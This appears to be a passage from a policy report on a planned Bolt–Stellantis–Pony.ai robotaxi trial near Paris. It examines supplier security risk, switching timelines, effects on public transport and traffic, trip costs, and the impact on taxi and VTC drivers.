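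Robotaxis raise more concern about interference than most products because they film the streets and receive software over a mobile network. Someone with access to the recordings could learn who visits a ministry or study the entrance to a military site. Anyone controlling the updates could stop the whole fleet at rush hour or change how the cars brake. The Chinese authorities could pressure a company with headquarters and engineers in China to cooperate, even if its managers wanted to refuse.

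The argument about leaked technology is weaker here because Pony.ai is well ahead of the European companies it would work with. In Paris, Pony.ai would gain experience of European streets and details of Stellantis's vehicle controls.

Dependence on Pony.ai may be the most lasting concern. Each kilometre driven near Paris would improve Pony.ai's software, and a European competitor would miss that experience. Once regulators had approved the van with Pony.ai's system, it would be expensive for Stellantis and Bolt to switch to another, and Pony.ai could raise its price. Another EU call on automated mobility, reproduced by EU Funding Assistance, already requires applicants to work to reduce external dependencies and weaknesses in supply chains.

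The EU has no general ban on Chinese driving software, and Pony.ai's presence in Zagreb and Luxembourg shows that national authorities will allow it. To obtain type approval, manufacturers must manage cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, but the requirement is the same for Chinese and German suppliers. The United States has banned driving software with links to China from new passenger cars, starting with 2027 models.

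Telecoms policy is a possible model for stricter rules. Under EU guidance on 5G networks, governments should assess a supplier's ownership, its links to a foreign state, the laws of its home country and its security practices. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict high-risk suppliers in other critical sectors. If the EU applied such a law to driving software, the Paris partners could lose their supplier after the trial had begun.

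### How good are the safeguards?

The usual first safeguard is to store data in Europe. This makes it harder to copy recordings in bulk, and the partners could require it by contract. But it does little if engineers in Guangzhou can open the files remotely, and it has no effect on software updates. To be useful, local storage needs strict access rules, European control of the encryption keys and a record of everything that leaves the system.

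Independent auditors can check compliance with those rules by inspecting the code that handles communications, looking for hidden connections and monitoring the data traffic from a test car. They would have more trouble with the neural networks that do the driving, because nobody can rule out a harmful reaction to a rare signal by reading millions of numerical weights. Each audit applies to only one version of the software, so auditors would have to return after important updates.

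European integration offers stronger protection if it gives the European companies real control. Stellantis could put a gateway between Pony.ai's computer and the mobile network, and let through only approved types of data. It could also require its own digital signature on every update, and Bolt could keep the power to recall the fleet. But the signature would offer no protection unless Stellantis's staff understood each update well enough to refuse it. Checking updates would also delay them, which could be dangerous when an update fixes a safety fault.

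Supporters of Chinese suppliers can also cite the shortage of mature European alternatives. Companies have deployed robotaxis mostly in the United States and China, according to Connected Automated Driving's *CCAM Association Cluster 6 Publishes new report*. Projects elsewhere in Europe also rely on Chinese technology: WeRide in Madrid, Momenta in Munich and Apollo Go in Switzerland, according to *Robotaxis are coming to Europe*, Newswav's copy of Katanich's article. Verne's service in Zagreb, which uses Pony.ai's system, began with ten taxis, according to Travel Tomorrow.

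This is a good reason to use Pony.ai for a small trial, which would let Europeans learn from an experienced developer and limit the damage from a security failure. It is a weaker reason to build a commercial network around one supplier, because European developers will not mature if European cities always buy the system that is ready first.

Bolt could extend its work with Nvidia from Madrid to Paris. Using American software would remove the concern about Chinese law, but the core technology would still come from outside Europe. Stellantis's British partner Wayve could receive Horizon funding because the United Kingdom is an associated country.

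### How long it would take to replace Pony.ai

Pony.ai's own start in Luxembourg gives a rough, probably pessimistic, guide to how long a new supplier would take. The company signed an agreement with the government in March 2024 and another with the bus operator Emile Weber that October, according to its *Emile Weber and Pony.ai Sign MoU to Promote Autonomous Mobility in Luxembourg* (2024). *Pony.ai obtains Luxembourg permit for Level 4 robotaxi testing* (Rani, 2025) reported that it received its test permit in April 2025. The last column of the table applies the same intervals to a new supplier that starts in January 2027.

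| Step | Pony.ai in Luxembourg | Months since the first step | New supplier at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the government | March 2024 | 0 | January 2027 |
| Agreement with a local operator | October 2024 | 7 | August 2027 |
| Test permit | April 2025 | 13 | February 2028 |
| Start of the test with Bolt | November 2026 | 32 | September 2029 |
| Planned end of that test | November 2027 | 44 | September 2030 |

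At that pace, a new supplier would finish testing only months before the end of 2030, too late for the partners' commercial ambition. But during the 19 months between the permit and Bolt's test, Pony.ai was already running road tests with Emile Weber in the commune of Lenningen, according to SMM's *Pony.ai begins Robotaxi road tests in Luxembourg*. A replacement could also join a partnership that already exists.

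A developer with experience on European roads might need six to twelve months to fit its sensors and computers to the van and test them on a closed track, followed by a year on public roads. A new sensor layout or a difficult brake interface could lengthen this estimate. If the developer started in January 2027, it would finish between July 2028 and January 2029. The partners could still begin in 2028 with safety operators on board, but driverless rides would probably slip by a year or more.

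After the change, Bolt could keep its booking system, Stellantis its backup brakes and steering, and the municipalities their chosen stopping places. But much of the evidence from Luxembourg would no longer apply, so the partners would have to redo the driving tests, the safety case and the checks of how the software responds when part of the van fails.

Changing suppliers would become much harder once the Paris trial has begun. If the partners did so in 2029, the first-phase evaluation would cover a driving system they no longer intended to use, and they would have about a year to test another before their 2030 target. If they applied for a grant, they would have to choose a supplier earlier, because a consortium has to say by 16 February 2027 who will do the work.

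## Whether driverless cars would complement public transport

Whichever company supplies the driving software, the partners justify the plan mainly by what it could do for public transport. Their argument rests on four claims:

1. The suburbs lack good transport for the first and last mile, outside peak hours and to employment areas.
2. Driverless cars can fill these gaps.
3. Most riders will come from private cars or will be making trips they do not make now.
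4. The service will stay in the gaps once it is commercial.

The partners assert that public transport has gaps and want the trial to test whether the cars can fill them. The argument that the cars would complement public transport also depends on where the riders would come from and where a commercial service would operate, which the partners do not discuss. A car that takes passengers off a bus competes with the bus, even if the service began as a link to the station.

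### Where the gaps are

The best-documented gaps in public transport are further out than the planned trial area. Valérie Pécresse, who heads both the region and Île-de-France Mobilités, estimates that about two million people live in the thinly populated outer suburbs, where conventional buses struggle to cover their costs, Kapela reported. Most of that territory is outside the Métropole du Grand Paris.

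The north-west of the Métropole is dense and has many stations, including those of the La Défense business district. Its railways mostly run towards central Paris, so a trip between two neighbouring suburbs can be slow even when both have a station. People who work late have few options after the metro closes, and a ten-minute walk to the station may be too far for an older person. These gaps are plausible, but the partners' release contains no figures on travel times, missed connections or jobs out of reach in the area.

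The Grand Paris Express, a set of new metro lines around the capital, should also narrow the rail gap. The western part of its line 15, planned for the early 2030s, will link Nanterre, La Défense and Saint-Denis without a detour through Paris. A commercial robotaxi service that started in 2030 could therefore become less useful within a few years, although the line would create new demand for short trips to its stations.

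Jin, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied 16.9 million ride-hailing trips in Shanghai in *Substitution or Complement?*. The share of trips that connected with public transport was highest in places 1.5 to 3 km from an ordinary metro station, since people closer in can walk. If the same holds near Paris, the partners should look for neighbourhoods at that distance, which are scarcer in the inner suburbs than in the outer ones.

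### Whether driverless cars can fill them

Driverless cars are much better suited to the late evening, when a bus might carry two people, than to the rush hour. If a round trip from a station took 20 minutes, the 33 vehicles in Bolt's first fleet could together take about 100 individuals or groups home in an hour. One suburban train can carry over 1,000 people.

*Quantifying the Improvement of Accessibility achieved via Shared Mobility on Demand* (2025) simulates a service that would complement public transport as the partners hope. The simulation covers 76,000 travellers around Paris-Saclay, a research and business district south-west of the capital, and includes four future metro lines and a tram line. Its on-demand service takes people only between their doors and a rail stop, so it cannot compete with the train by carrying them past the station. The partners have not proposed such a rule,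 and Saclay is far less built up than the inner north-west.

Île-de-France already has some experience with using automated vehicles to fill gaps in public transport. Renault Group's *Paris-Saclay Autonomous Lab* describes a shuttle that the partners planned to run from Massy station between half past midnight and 3 a.m., serving four stops over nearly 6 km. It was to use an existing bus lane, which is much easier for an automated vehicle than ordinary streets. On the A10 motorway, two electric minibuses have carried passengers since March 2026 and covered 40,000 km in six months, according to Caradisiac's *Première mondiale sur l'A10* (2026). Caradisiac describes them as driverless, but Kapela wrote the same month that no shuttle or robotaxi in the region had yet run without an operator on board.

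Robotaxis can also get in the way of public transport. During a power cut on 20 December 2025, groups of Waymo cars stopped in the streets of San Francisco. In a filing to the state regulator, the city cited reports that the cars had held up transit and traffic. It also cited three cases in which driverless cars directly affected the fire service. A stopped van on a narrow bus route near Paris could delay more people than it carries in a day.

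Driverless cars could probably fill some of the gaps in public transport, especially late at night, if they prove reliable. Their riders would not necessarily be the people whom public transport now serves poorly.

### Where the riders would come from

No European robotaxi service is yet large enough to show whether driverless cars would complement public transport, so the best evidence comes from ride-hailing with drivers. Jin and colleagues compared their results with those of earlier studies, some of which appear here.

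| Place and year | Evidence | Trips that replaced public transport, or could have | Trips that connected with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver, 2016 | Survey of 311 people | 22% | 1% |
| Santiago, Chile, 2017 | Survey of 1,529 people | 38% | 3% |
| Chicago, 2019–2020 | 2.1 million trip records | 47% | 2% |
| Shanghai, centre, 2016 | Trip records | 38% | 5% |
| Shanghai, suburbs, 2016 | Trip records | 15% | 10% |
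| Shanghai, 2022 | 16.9 million trip records | 9% | 9% |

In surveys, riders say how they would otherwise have travelled, while researchers use trip records to work out whether public transport offered a reasonable alternative. For the 2022 Shanghai data, that meant a walk of no more than 400 m, at most two changes and no more than 15 extra minutes, along with a limit on relative cost. Someone with a heavy suitcase might have had such an alternative and still not have taken it. Jin and colleagues give a range of 5% to 22%, depending on the limits chosen.

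The 2022 figures are the most favourable to the partners. They cover most of the city's ride-hailing companies and suggest that a mature service can bring riders to public transport as often as it replaces it. But Shanghai's metro had grown since 2016, and part of the improvement may come from a change of method, because Jin and colleagues identified connecting trips from the station names that passengers typed into the app. Even in 2022, more than 80% of trips neither connected with public transport nor could reasonably have been made by it, and the records cannot show whether those riders would otherwise have driven, taken a taxi or stayed at home.

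The suburban results also support the partners' case. In both years, trips near the edge of Shanghai were more likely than trips in the centre to connect passengers to public transport, and less likely to replace it. The inner suburbs of Paris probably fall between Shanghai's edge and its centre.

There is less evidence about robotaxis themselves, and it is less encouraging. In 2021, half of robotaxi riders in China told researchers that they used to walk, cycle or take public transport, according to TransportXtra. Many of those services were new and some were cheap or free, so paying riders near Paris might behave differently.

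Early riders may also come from ride-hailing. YipitData, which analyses emailed receipts, followed 268 people in three American markets who began using Waymo in late 2025. Before then, they had taken 72% more Uber trips than comparable riders who never tried Waymo. If Bolt's first passengers are mostly its own regular customers, the trial would do little to harm or complement public transport.

The claim also combines two groups that would affect traffic differently. A commuter who gives up driving takes a car off the road. An older woman who can now visit a friend in the evening gains something valuable, but her trip adds traffic. The roads could therefore get busier even if the partners attract both groups.

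### How much traffic the cars would add

The change in traffic for every 100 passenger-kilometres that robotaxis carry is:

100/(*o*(1 − *e*)) − 100*c*/*k*

Here *o* is the average number of passengers in a robotaxi when it is occupied, and *e* is the share of its distance that it drives empty. The share of passenger-kilometres drawn from private cars is *c*, and *k* is the average number of people in those cars. The first part of the formula gives the distance the robotaxis drive, and the second gives the private driving they replace. The result is in vehicle-kilometres.

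California has the best data, because its regulator makes companies report their empty driving. In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim (2026) analysed 13.8 million Waymo trips between August 2023 and December 2025 and found that the cars drove 46% of their distance without a passenger. Monthly figures compiled by Platform Aeronaut put the share at 45% for 2025, with an average of 1.32 passengers over the rest of the distance.

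If half the driverless travel near Paris replaced travel in private cars carrying 1.3 people each (both assumptions), every 100 passenger-kilometres would add about 99 vehicle-kilometres of traffic (100/(1.32 × 0.55) − 50/1.3). Even if every rider had switched from a private car, traffic would rise by 61 vehicle-kilometres, because driverless cars would drive empty to collect riders, which private cars rarely do.

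Sharing changes the result, as the table shows. The figures for shared rides are illustrative.

| Type of ride | On board (*o*) | Driven empty (*e*) | Added traffic if 25% comes from cars | If 50% does | If all does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passenger | 1.0 | 45% | +163 | +143 | +105 |
| Waymo average, 2025 | 1.32 | 45% | +119 | +99 | +61 |
| Shared van | 2.5 | 35% | +42 | +23 | −15 |
| Shared shuttle | 4.0 | 30% | +16 | −3 | −41 |

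A shared van would cut traffic only if more than 80% of the travel it carried replaced travel by car, and a shuttle only if more than 46% did. Detours to collect other passengers would raise both thresholds.

Getting people to share rides is hard. Abdelhalim found that Waymo trips carried about 1.4 people on average throughout the period, and cites earlier research suggesting that automation will not overcome people's reluctance to share. In Platform Aeronaut's data, passengers per trip jumped from 1.26 in March 2026 to 1.56 in April, a change so sudden that it probably reflects a new way of counting. Even the June figures imply more traffic if every rider had switched from travelling by car.

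Growth may not solve empty driving either. Waymo's empty distance per trip fell from 5.1 miles in August 2023 to 2.8 at the end of 2025, but the share of its distance driven empty has stayed at 43% to 45% since mid-2025. Smaller fleets can do worse, as Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, did in June 2026, when it drove 56.7% of its distance empty, according to Platform Aeronaut. Bolt's first vehicles near Paris could easily drive a similar share of their distance empty, and expansion would not necessarily halve that share.

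However, the formula overstates the traffic robotaxis would add on some trips to stations, because it counts each ride as replacing a drive of the same length in a normally occupied car. A parent who drives a teenager 2 km to the station and returns alone covers 4 km. Replacing 100 passenger-kilometres of such lifts with robotaxi rides would remove 200 vehicle-kilometres and add 138, a net saving of 62.

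The saving is larger if a short ride persuades someone to take the train instead of driving to work. If a 2 km robotaxi ride replaced a 15 km commute by car, the service would avoid adding traffic if only about one rider in four had switched from driving. This is the partners' best case, but in the ride-hailing studies above, no more than about a tenth of trips connected with public transport, and some of those riders would have walked or taken a bus to the station.

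Congestion also depends on the time of day. An extra car delays hardly anyone at 11 p.m. but adds to queues at 8:30 a.m., so a service that ran mainly at night could greatly increase the distance driven while adding very little congestion.

Ride-hailing added to congestion in San Francisco, accounting for about half of the increase between 2010 and 2016, according to a city report quoted by Streetsblog NYC (2026). The report calls it "reasonable to expect" that driverless services may have a similar effect, though this forecast is based on ride-hailing rather than measurements of robotaxis. Replacing a ride-hailing car with a robotaxi should make little difference to traffic, since cars with drivers also run empty for more than 40% of their distance, according to an estimate that Abdelhalim cites.

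### Whether a commercial service would stay in the gaps

A robotaxi earns nothing while it waits or drives empty, so its operator wants many trips close together at all hours. Buses and metros also work best in those conditions. TransportXtra warns that cheap robotaxis could draw passengers from the most profitable bus, rail and tram routes, though they could also help transport authorities that are short of money and drivers. In polling by the campaign group Clean Cities, support was higher in city centres (40%) than in suburbs (34%).

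Charlotte Eisner told Kapela that Bolt was there to provide volume to carmakers and technology suppliers, and the company will not go beyond 33 vehicles unless there is a way to operate on a large scale. Wanting that scale is reasonable for a business, but hard to reconcile with a service that runs mainly late at night and between quiet streets and stations.

Studies of ride-hailing have found different effects on public transport as the market grows. Sadowsky and Nelson (2017), as summarised by Jin and colleagues, compared public transport use in American cities before and after ride-hailing companies arrived, and concluded that the companies first complemented public transport and later replaced part of it. Jin and colleagues found the opposite trend in Shanghai. One difference is that Shanghai kept expanding its public transport network, as Greater Paris is doing, which gives Bolt and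 Stellantis some reason for optimism.

Robotaxis do not always stay in city centres. Waymo has recently extended its existing markets into less dense suburbs while still serving the centres, and Abdelhalim links its longer trips since mid-2025 partly to this expansion.

Limiting the service to an authorised area would not be enough to keep it from competing with public transport, because a car that can take someone from a station to a hospital can also follow a bus route from one end to the other. The authorities would also need a rule about which trips the cars can make, such as the one in the Saclay simulation, or fares that make a ride to the station cheap and a ride alongside the metro expensive. Otherwise, there is little reason to expect a commercial operator to turn down profitable trips.

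### Three other projects in the region

Three other groups are preparing driverless passenger services in the region, with different purposes in mind. *Stellantis, Wayve, Nvidia et Uber s’allient pour déployer des véhicules autonomes* (Kapela, 2026) describes the least specific of the plans.

| Project | Vehicle | Area | Start | Fleet | Public role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Île-de-France Mobilités | Minibus for 8 to 12 people, supplier not chosen | Paris-Saclay | Early 2028 | More than 20 in 2028–2029, more than 100 by 2030 | Plans and pays for the service |
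| G7 and Milla | Electric Milla vehicle | Clichy | 2028 | 10 at first, about 100 hoped for in 2030 | The town is a partner |
| Stellantis, Wayve, Nvidia and Uber | Stellantis L4-Ready vehicle with Wayve's software | France, with Paris as a hub | Not given | Not given | Government support |
| Bolt, Stellantis and the Métropole | Stellantis L4-Ready vehicle | Up to five north-western municipalities | 2028 | Up to 33 at first | The Métropole coordinates and oversees the evaluation |

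The Île-de-France Mobilités plan fits most easily into public transport. Passengers will book a shared shuttle and travel with Navigo, the region's transport card. The authority has set aside €20 million a year for vehicles, maintenance and a remote supervision centre, and intends to invite bids in 2027. It wants to serve night workers, older people and young workers who cannot afford a car, much the same groups the Bolt partners want to serve.

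Pécresse rejects individual robotaxis because she does not want to put more cars on the road. Her authority cites an average of 0.73 passengers per vehicle in California. The average is below one because it includes the distance driven empty, and it is close to the 0.72 that follows from Platform Aeronaut's 2025 data. The equivalent figure for private cars would be close to 1.3, since they rarely drive empty.

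Her objection is sound for solo rides, but a larger vehicle does not guarantee more passengers. A 12-seat shuttle carrying one nurse home at 2 a.m. adds as much traffic as a robotaxi and uses more energy. The authority also plans to begin in Saclay, which Kapela calls a high-density area, rather than in the sparsely populated places that it says need the service most. Like the Bolt partners, it has chosen a convenient place to test, so its first results may provide little information about the outer suburbs.

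The G7 project is the closest to Bolt's in location and purpose. Its backers want to help people reach a station, get home from the metro or move around when walking is difficult, Olivier reported. Milla already has experience nearby with the A10 minibuses, which are its vehicles and carry up to 14 passengers each, according to a DGITM project sheet (2023). Clichy covers only about 3 km² and has metro and railway stations, so the hoped-for fleet of 100 vehicles, or more than 30 per square kilometre, would almost certainly have to serve trips well beyond the town.

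Wayve, Stellantis, Nvidia and Uber put less emphasis on public transport. Kapela says Paris appeals to them partly because of the region's large VTC market, French investment in AI and a government willing to adapt its rules. This suggests that their service would initially compete with ride-hailing. The companies say their local transport partners will consult unions and municipalities, but have not linked the cars to the region's tickets or timetables.

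If all four projects went ahead, separate fleets could wait outside the same stations and drive empty past one another's customers. A shared booking system could reduce this, and Île-de-France Mobilités would be the natural body to run one. The French planning agency (HCSP, 2026) calls for thinking about autonomous transport as a "system", but none of the four projects has announced a link with the others.

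### Results that would settle the argument

The planned evaluation covers mobility and links with public transport, but the partners have not said which results would count as success. They should do so before the trial starts, so that the results cannot influence their choice of thresholds. The thresholds suggested below are based on the evidence above.

| Claim | What to measure | Result in its favour | Result against it |
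|---|---|---|---|
| The gaps exist | Door-to-door time by public transport for each trip requested | Most trips would have taken far longer or been impossible | Most had a good alternative |
| The cars can fill them | Waiting times and refused requests, by hour and for wheelchair users | Short waits late at night and far from stations | Long waits or refusals when buses are scarce |
| Riders come from cars or make new trips | A survey about the trip just made | Less than a fifth would have used public transport, walked or cycled | A third or more would have |
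| The cars do not add much traffic | Passenger-kilometres divided by all kilometres driven | Above 1.3, so that traffic can fall | Near California's 0.72, with many trips at peak times |
| The service stays in the gaps | Trips during a period at commercial fares | The share of trips to stations and at night holds up | Cars shift to busy daytime routes |

A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen trips would measure the share drawn from public transport to within about three percentage points. The evaluator should ask how each passenger would otherwise have made that trip, because a person who owns a car may still have taken the bus that day. The evaluator should also survey people who requested a ride and did not get one, since what they did instead is direct evidence of how they would travel without the service.

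Bus ticket data would be much less useful at this scale. If 33 vehicles each made 20 trips a day with 1.3 passengers, they would carry about 860 people. Even if a third of them would otherwise have used public transport, operators would lose fewer than 300 passengers a day across up to five municipalities. That is too few to distinguish from the effects of weather, strikes and school holidays, so unchanged bus ridership would not show that the service was harmless.

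California offers a model for the data. Under CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, companies must report the number of passengers on each trip, the distance to each pick-up, the waiting time between trips and the wheelchair-accessible rides they could not provide. The public sees much of this only in redacted form. Near Paris, the evaluator would also need to know where and when every trip started and ended, which the promised "aggregated operational data" might not include.

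The last claim is the hardest for a pilot to test. While an evaluator is watching a small, supervised fleet, Bolt has every reason to concentrate the cars on stations and late evenings. A few months at commercial fares, with Bolt free to send the cars wherever demand is highest, would be a better test. If the cars then shifted towards busy daytime routes, the Métropole and Île-de-France Mobilités would know which limits to demand before any expansion to 30 municipalities.

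## Fleet size, cost and the effect on drivers

The cost of a trip will largely determine whether the cars stay on quiet evening trips or move to busy daytime routes. Bolt has published no costs for Greater Paris. The only fleet figure is still the maximum of 33 vehicles that Charlotte Eisner gave Kapela. Bolt's condition for going further is a clear path to large-scale operations.

### From 33 vehicles to 100,000

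Eisner did not say whether all 33 vehicles were for Paris. Her remark suggests that they were, because she was talking about testing "the service" at the launch of the Paris plan. But Kapela introduces the remark by saying that Bolt needs enough volume across the continent, and the WebWire release gives no fleet size. Bolt already has five cars in Luxembourg and plans a pilot around Helsinki in 2027. It declined to say how many vehicles it would use there or who would pay for them, according to *Bolt plans driverless vehicle pilot in Helsinki region for 2027* (Browning, 2026). It is safest to assume that Greater Paris would get at most 33 vehicles, and fewer if the figure covers other cities.

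If each vehicle made two trips an hour for 12 hours a day, 33 vehicles would make 792 trips a day, or one for every 9,100 of the Métropole's 7.2 million inhabitants. The service would be more noticeable if it were confined to five suburban municipalities of average size. They have about 200,000 inhabitants between them, so there would be one trip a day for every 250 people.

Two trips an hour is also a demanding schedule. If a passenger travels 5 km and the car drives empty for 45% of its distance, as Waymo's cars do in California, each trip requires about 9 km of driving. At 20 km/h that takes 27 minutes, which leaves three minutes of each half hour for boarding, charging and waiting for the next customer.

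Bolt aims to have 100,000 vehicles by 2035, about 3,000 times the size of this first fleet. Browning reported that they would be spread across Europe and the wider UNECE region. UNECE is a United Nations commission whose region includes Turkey, Central Asia and North America. Bolt wants the vehicles "on its platform", so other companies could own some of them. At least 25,000 are to come from the carmaker Lucid, and Bolt intends to own and operate those, according to Claims Journal's *Lucid, Bolt Team up to Deploy 25,000 Robotaxis Across Europe* (2026). San Vicente (2026) pointed out in *25 000 taxis autonomes en Europe* that the Lucid plan has no budget, firm order or precise date.

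*Robotaxis* (2026), a report from the University of St. Gallen, puts the world's fleet at about 8,000 robotaxis at the end of 2025 and forecasts 18,000 a year later. Bolt's goal of 100,000 by the end of 2035 is more than five times the larger number. A fleet of 33 vehicles at the end of 2028 would have to double about every seven months to reach it, while the world's fleet has been doubling about every ten. Vehicles in other cities would give Bolt a head start, but the goal is still very ambitious.

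The plan would also change Bolt's business. Today its drivers usually buy or lease their own cars, so Bolt can enter a city without paying for a fleet. *Robotaxis* cites a 2024 estimate of more than $200,000 per driverless vehicle. At $200,000 each, 33 vehicles would cost $6.6 million and 100,000 would cost $20 billion. Prices should fall well before 2035, but someone would still have to raise billions of dollars to buy 100,000 vehicles.

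Bolt's demand for a clear path makes sense given the fixed costs. Suppose it costs €20 million to adapt the driving system, complete the French safety demonstration and set up a control room. Spread over five years of trips, this would add almost €14 to the cost of each trip with a fleet of 33 vehicles, but only 30 cents with 1,500.

The public authorities need the results of the trial before they can sensibly promise Bolt a large market, because the evaluation could not change much after such a promise. They could let the fleet grow in steps and publish the threshold for each step in advance. Bolt would then know what it had to achieve, and the authorities could refuse an expansion if it fell short.

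### What a trip might cost

*Robotaxis* puts the cost of driverless ride-hailing in the United States at $5 to $10 per kilometre, well above that of a conventional taxi. For 2035, it cites forecasts of $0.40 to $1.10 per kilometre in Europe and the United States. At these rates, a 5 km trip would cost $25 to $50 today and $2 to $5.50 in 2035.

A rough calculation for Greater Paris shows how the costs would break down. It assumes that each vehicle makes 24 passenger trips of 5 km a day, drives 45% of its total distance empty and lasts five years, or about 400,000 km. The vehicle price and the share of empty driving come from published figures. The other inputs are illustrative because the partners have released no figures of their own.

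| Item | Assumption | Cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, including sensors and computers | €175,000 (about $200,000) over five years | €4.00 |
| Driving software | Fee of €0.20 per km | €1.80 |
| Energy | 30 kWh per 100 km at €0.25 per kWh | €0.70 |
| Cleaning, depot and maintenance | €48 a day | €2.00 |
| Insurance | €4,000 a year | €0.45 |
| Remote assistance | One person per ten cars at €30 an hour | €1.50 |
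| **Total** | | **€10.45** |

Empty driving accounts for only about €1.10 of the energy and software costs, but it also takes up 12 minutes of every half-hour, when the car could be carrying someone. Insurance matters little in this estimate, since even a discount as large as Pony.ai's in China would save less than 30 cents a trip.

For comparison, a short VTC trip might cost the passenger €12. This assumes that the driver receives €9, the minimum per trip that platforms and drivers' organisations agreed on in December 2023, and that the platform keeps the other €3, a quarter of the fare. The driverless trip would be €1.55 cheaper before VAT at 10% and interest at 5% on the vehicle, which would eliminate the difference. Bolt would also have to pay for its offices and marketing, and cover the fixed costs of entering France.

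The result depends mostly on how busy the car is and whether anyone is sitting in the driver's seat.

| Change to the calculation | Cost per trip |
|---|---|
| None | €10.45 |
| 30% empty driving instead of 45% | €9.90 |
| Vehicle costs €60,000 | €7.80 |
| One remote assistant per three cars | €13.95 |
| 12 trips a day instead of 24 | €18.40 |
| Late evenings only, eight trips in four hours | €23.35 |
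| A safety operator in every car, at €30 an hour | €25.45 |

A safety operator more than doubles the cost, so a supervised trial cannot pay for itself at VTC prices. Without the operator, the cost per trip depends mainly on how many trips the car makes each day. It needs about 20 to break even at the €12 fare, before tax and interest. A €60,000 vehicle would need only 14, so a cheaper van from Stellantis could help the service more than a small improvement in its routes.

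The late-evening figure complicates the partners' goal of serving off-peak travel. A human driver can go home when demand is low, but a company that owns a €175,000 vehicle pays for it even when it is idle. Bolt would need daytime trips to cover the cost of the evening ones, but public transport often already serves the busiest daytime routes.

An on-demand bus has the opposite cost structure. If the bus and its driver cost €60 an hour, carrying three passengers an hour costs €20 each, and carrying ten costs €6 each. The driverless car costs €10.45 per trip, or about €7.50 per passenger with 1.4 people on board. On these assumptions, the car is cheaper until the bus carries more than eight passengers an hour. If the car ran only in the late evening, at nearly €17 per passenger, the bus would be cheaper with four passengers an hour. A driverless minibus could cost less per passenger than either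 if enough people were willing to share it.

According to *Robotaxis*, Pony.ai's vehicles in Guangzhou and Shenzhen now earn enough to cover their own costs, though this revenue may not cover the company's research spending. *Robotaxis* also projects that costs will remain lower in China than in Europe because staff and hardware are cheaper there. The Chinese results are a reason to take the business seriously, but they don't establish that 33 vans near Paris would break even.

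### Who pays if fares are too low

With safety operators in every car and 792 trips a day, the pilot would cost about €7.4 million a year on the assumptions above. If every passenger paid €12, fares would bring in €3.5 million, and Bolt and its partners would have to cover the remaining €3.9 million. If rides were free, they would have to cover the full amount. Bolt has said it is willing to invest in the first vehicles, but it has not said how long it would cover the losses or whether Stellantis and Pony.ai would share them. An EU grant could help, but it would probably provide no more than a few million euros over the whole project.

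A company can accept losses during a trial because it hopes to earn the money back later. It is harder to fund a permanent service that residents value but that never makes a profit. The operator could raise fares, cut evening hours, use profits from busy routes or ask for a subsidy. *Robotaxis* suggests including robotaxis in subsidised public transport in some outlying areas, where they may bring the most benefit but the least revenue. It does not make the same case for dense suburbs like those in the north-west of Greater Paris, which already have many ways to travel.

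Other cities decided earlier what role public authorities would play. In Hamburg's ALIKE project, the city commissions and funds the public transport operator Hochbahn to run driverless vehicles with MOIA, a Volkswagen subsidiary. Around Helsinki, the regional transport authority is already one of Bolt's partners. In Greater Paris, Île-de-France Mobilités would be the natural source of a subsidy, but it is not part of the Bolt project and prefers shared shuttles.

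If the authority did subsidise Bolt's cars, it would be wise to pay only for specific trips, such as journeys to a station after 10 p.m. or journeys by wheelchair users. A payment for every trip would reward Bolt for carrying people who could have taken the bus. The authority would also need to see Bolt's actual costs, because an operator has an incentive to claim that profitable trips need support.

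### Taxi and VTC drivers in the Paris region

The Paris area has around 20,000 taxis and tens of thousands of VTC drivers. Taxi and VTC drivers work under different rules and have different things to lose.

Taxis can pick people up in the street and wait at ranks, and the authorities regulate their fares. Many owner-drivers bought their licence from an earlier holder, often with a loan, and hope to sell it when they retire, so competition from robotaxis could reduce their savings as well as their income. VTC drivers can only take pre-booked trips. They need a professional card but no costly licence, so newcomers can more easily join them and compete for the same work.

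Most VTC drivers are self-employed and pay for their own car, energy, insurance and social contributions. Two trips an hour at the €9 minimum bring in €18 before these costs. Drivers earn more on longer trips and nothing while waiting for a request.

Platforms such as Bolt and Uber decide which drivers receive a request and what they earn from it. In 2020 France's highest court for civil cases ruled that an Uber driver was an employee, but the ruling did not automatically change the status of other drivers. An EU directive requires member states to presume employment when a platform directs and controls the work, and they had to put it into law by 2 December 2026. Better protection for drivers could raise the cost of their trips, which would give platforms another reason to use autonomous vehicles.

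Bolt currently earns a commission whichever driver takes a trip. If it owned driverless cars, it would have a conflict of interest, because it would compete with its own drivers while deciding who gets each request. An idle car would still cost Bolt money, whereas an idle driver costs it almost nothing. Bolt would therefore be tempted to send its own cars first and leave drivers the trips at rush hour, in bad weather and to places the cars cannot reach. Regulators could require Bolt to publish its rules for assigning trips and let an auditor check them.

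### What drivers have said

Kapela's report on the launch quotes no driver or union, and the partners have not given drivers' organisations a role in the project. The evaluation will cover "social effects", but the partners have not said whether these include drivers' incomes. The rival plan involving Wayve and Uber does provide for consulting unions.

Taxi drivers have demonstrated in Paris against VTCs over what they see as disorder at the airports, as franceinfo reported in *Les taxis manifestent à Paris contre le "chaos" des VTC*. That protest was not about driverless cars, but it suggests that taxi drivers would object to another competitor with lighter obligations. VTC drivers may well join them.

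Taxi companies do not necessarily share their drivers' interests. A company that handles bookings can send a driverless car as easily as a taxi, but an owner-driver who depends on those bookings has no such alternative. The taxi company G7 is behind the Clichy bid, although Olivier notes that driverless rides are still some way off.

Opposition is more open in London, where Waymo and Wayve are preparing services. Some taxi drivers there have talked about staging minor collisions and blinding the cars' sensors, according to *À Londres, des chauffeurs de taxi sont prêts à une guérilla* (Baut, 2026), which draws on a *Financial Times* investigation. Both tactics could injure people. The threats come from some drivers and are not union policy, but the partners in Greater Paris would be unwise to wait until 2028 to talk to drivers.

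### Drivers' trips and pay in robotaxi cities

Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid trips a week in ten cities by March 2026, according to *Robotaxis*. About 7,000 full-time drivers would be needed to make that many trips, at two trips an hour and 35 hours a week. This figure is not the number of jobs lost, because some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, used their own car or stayed at home.

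Waymo has very likely taken some trips from drivers. YipitData found that new Waymo riders had been unusually frequent Uber customers, which suggests that drivers risk losing some of their best business, but the finding does not show how many trips they lost or what happened to their pay.

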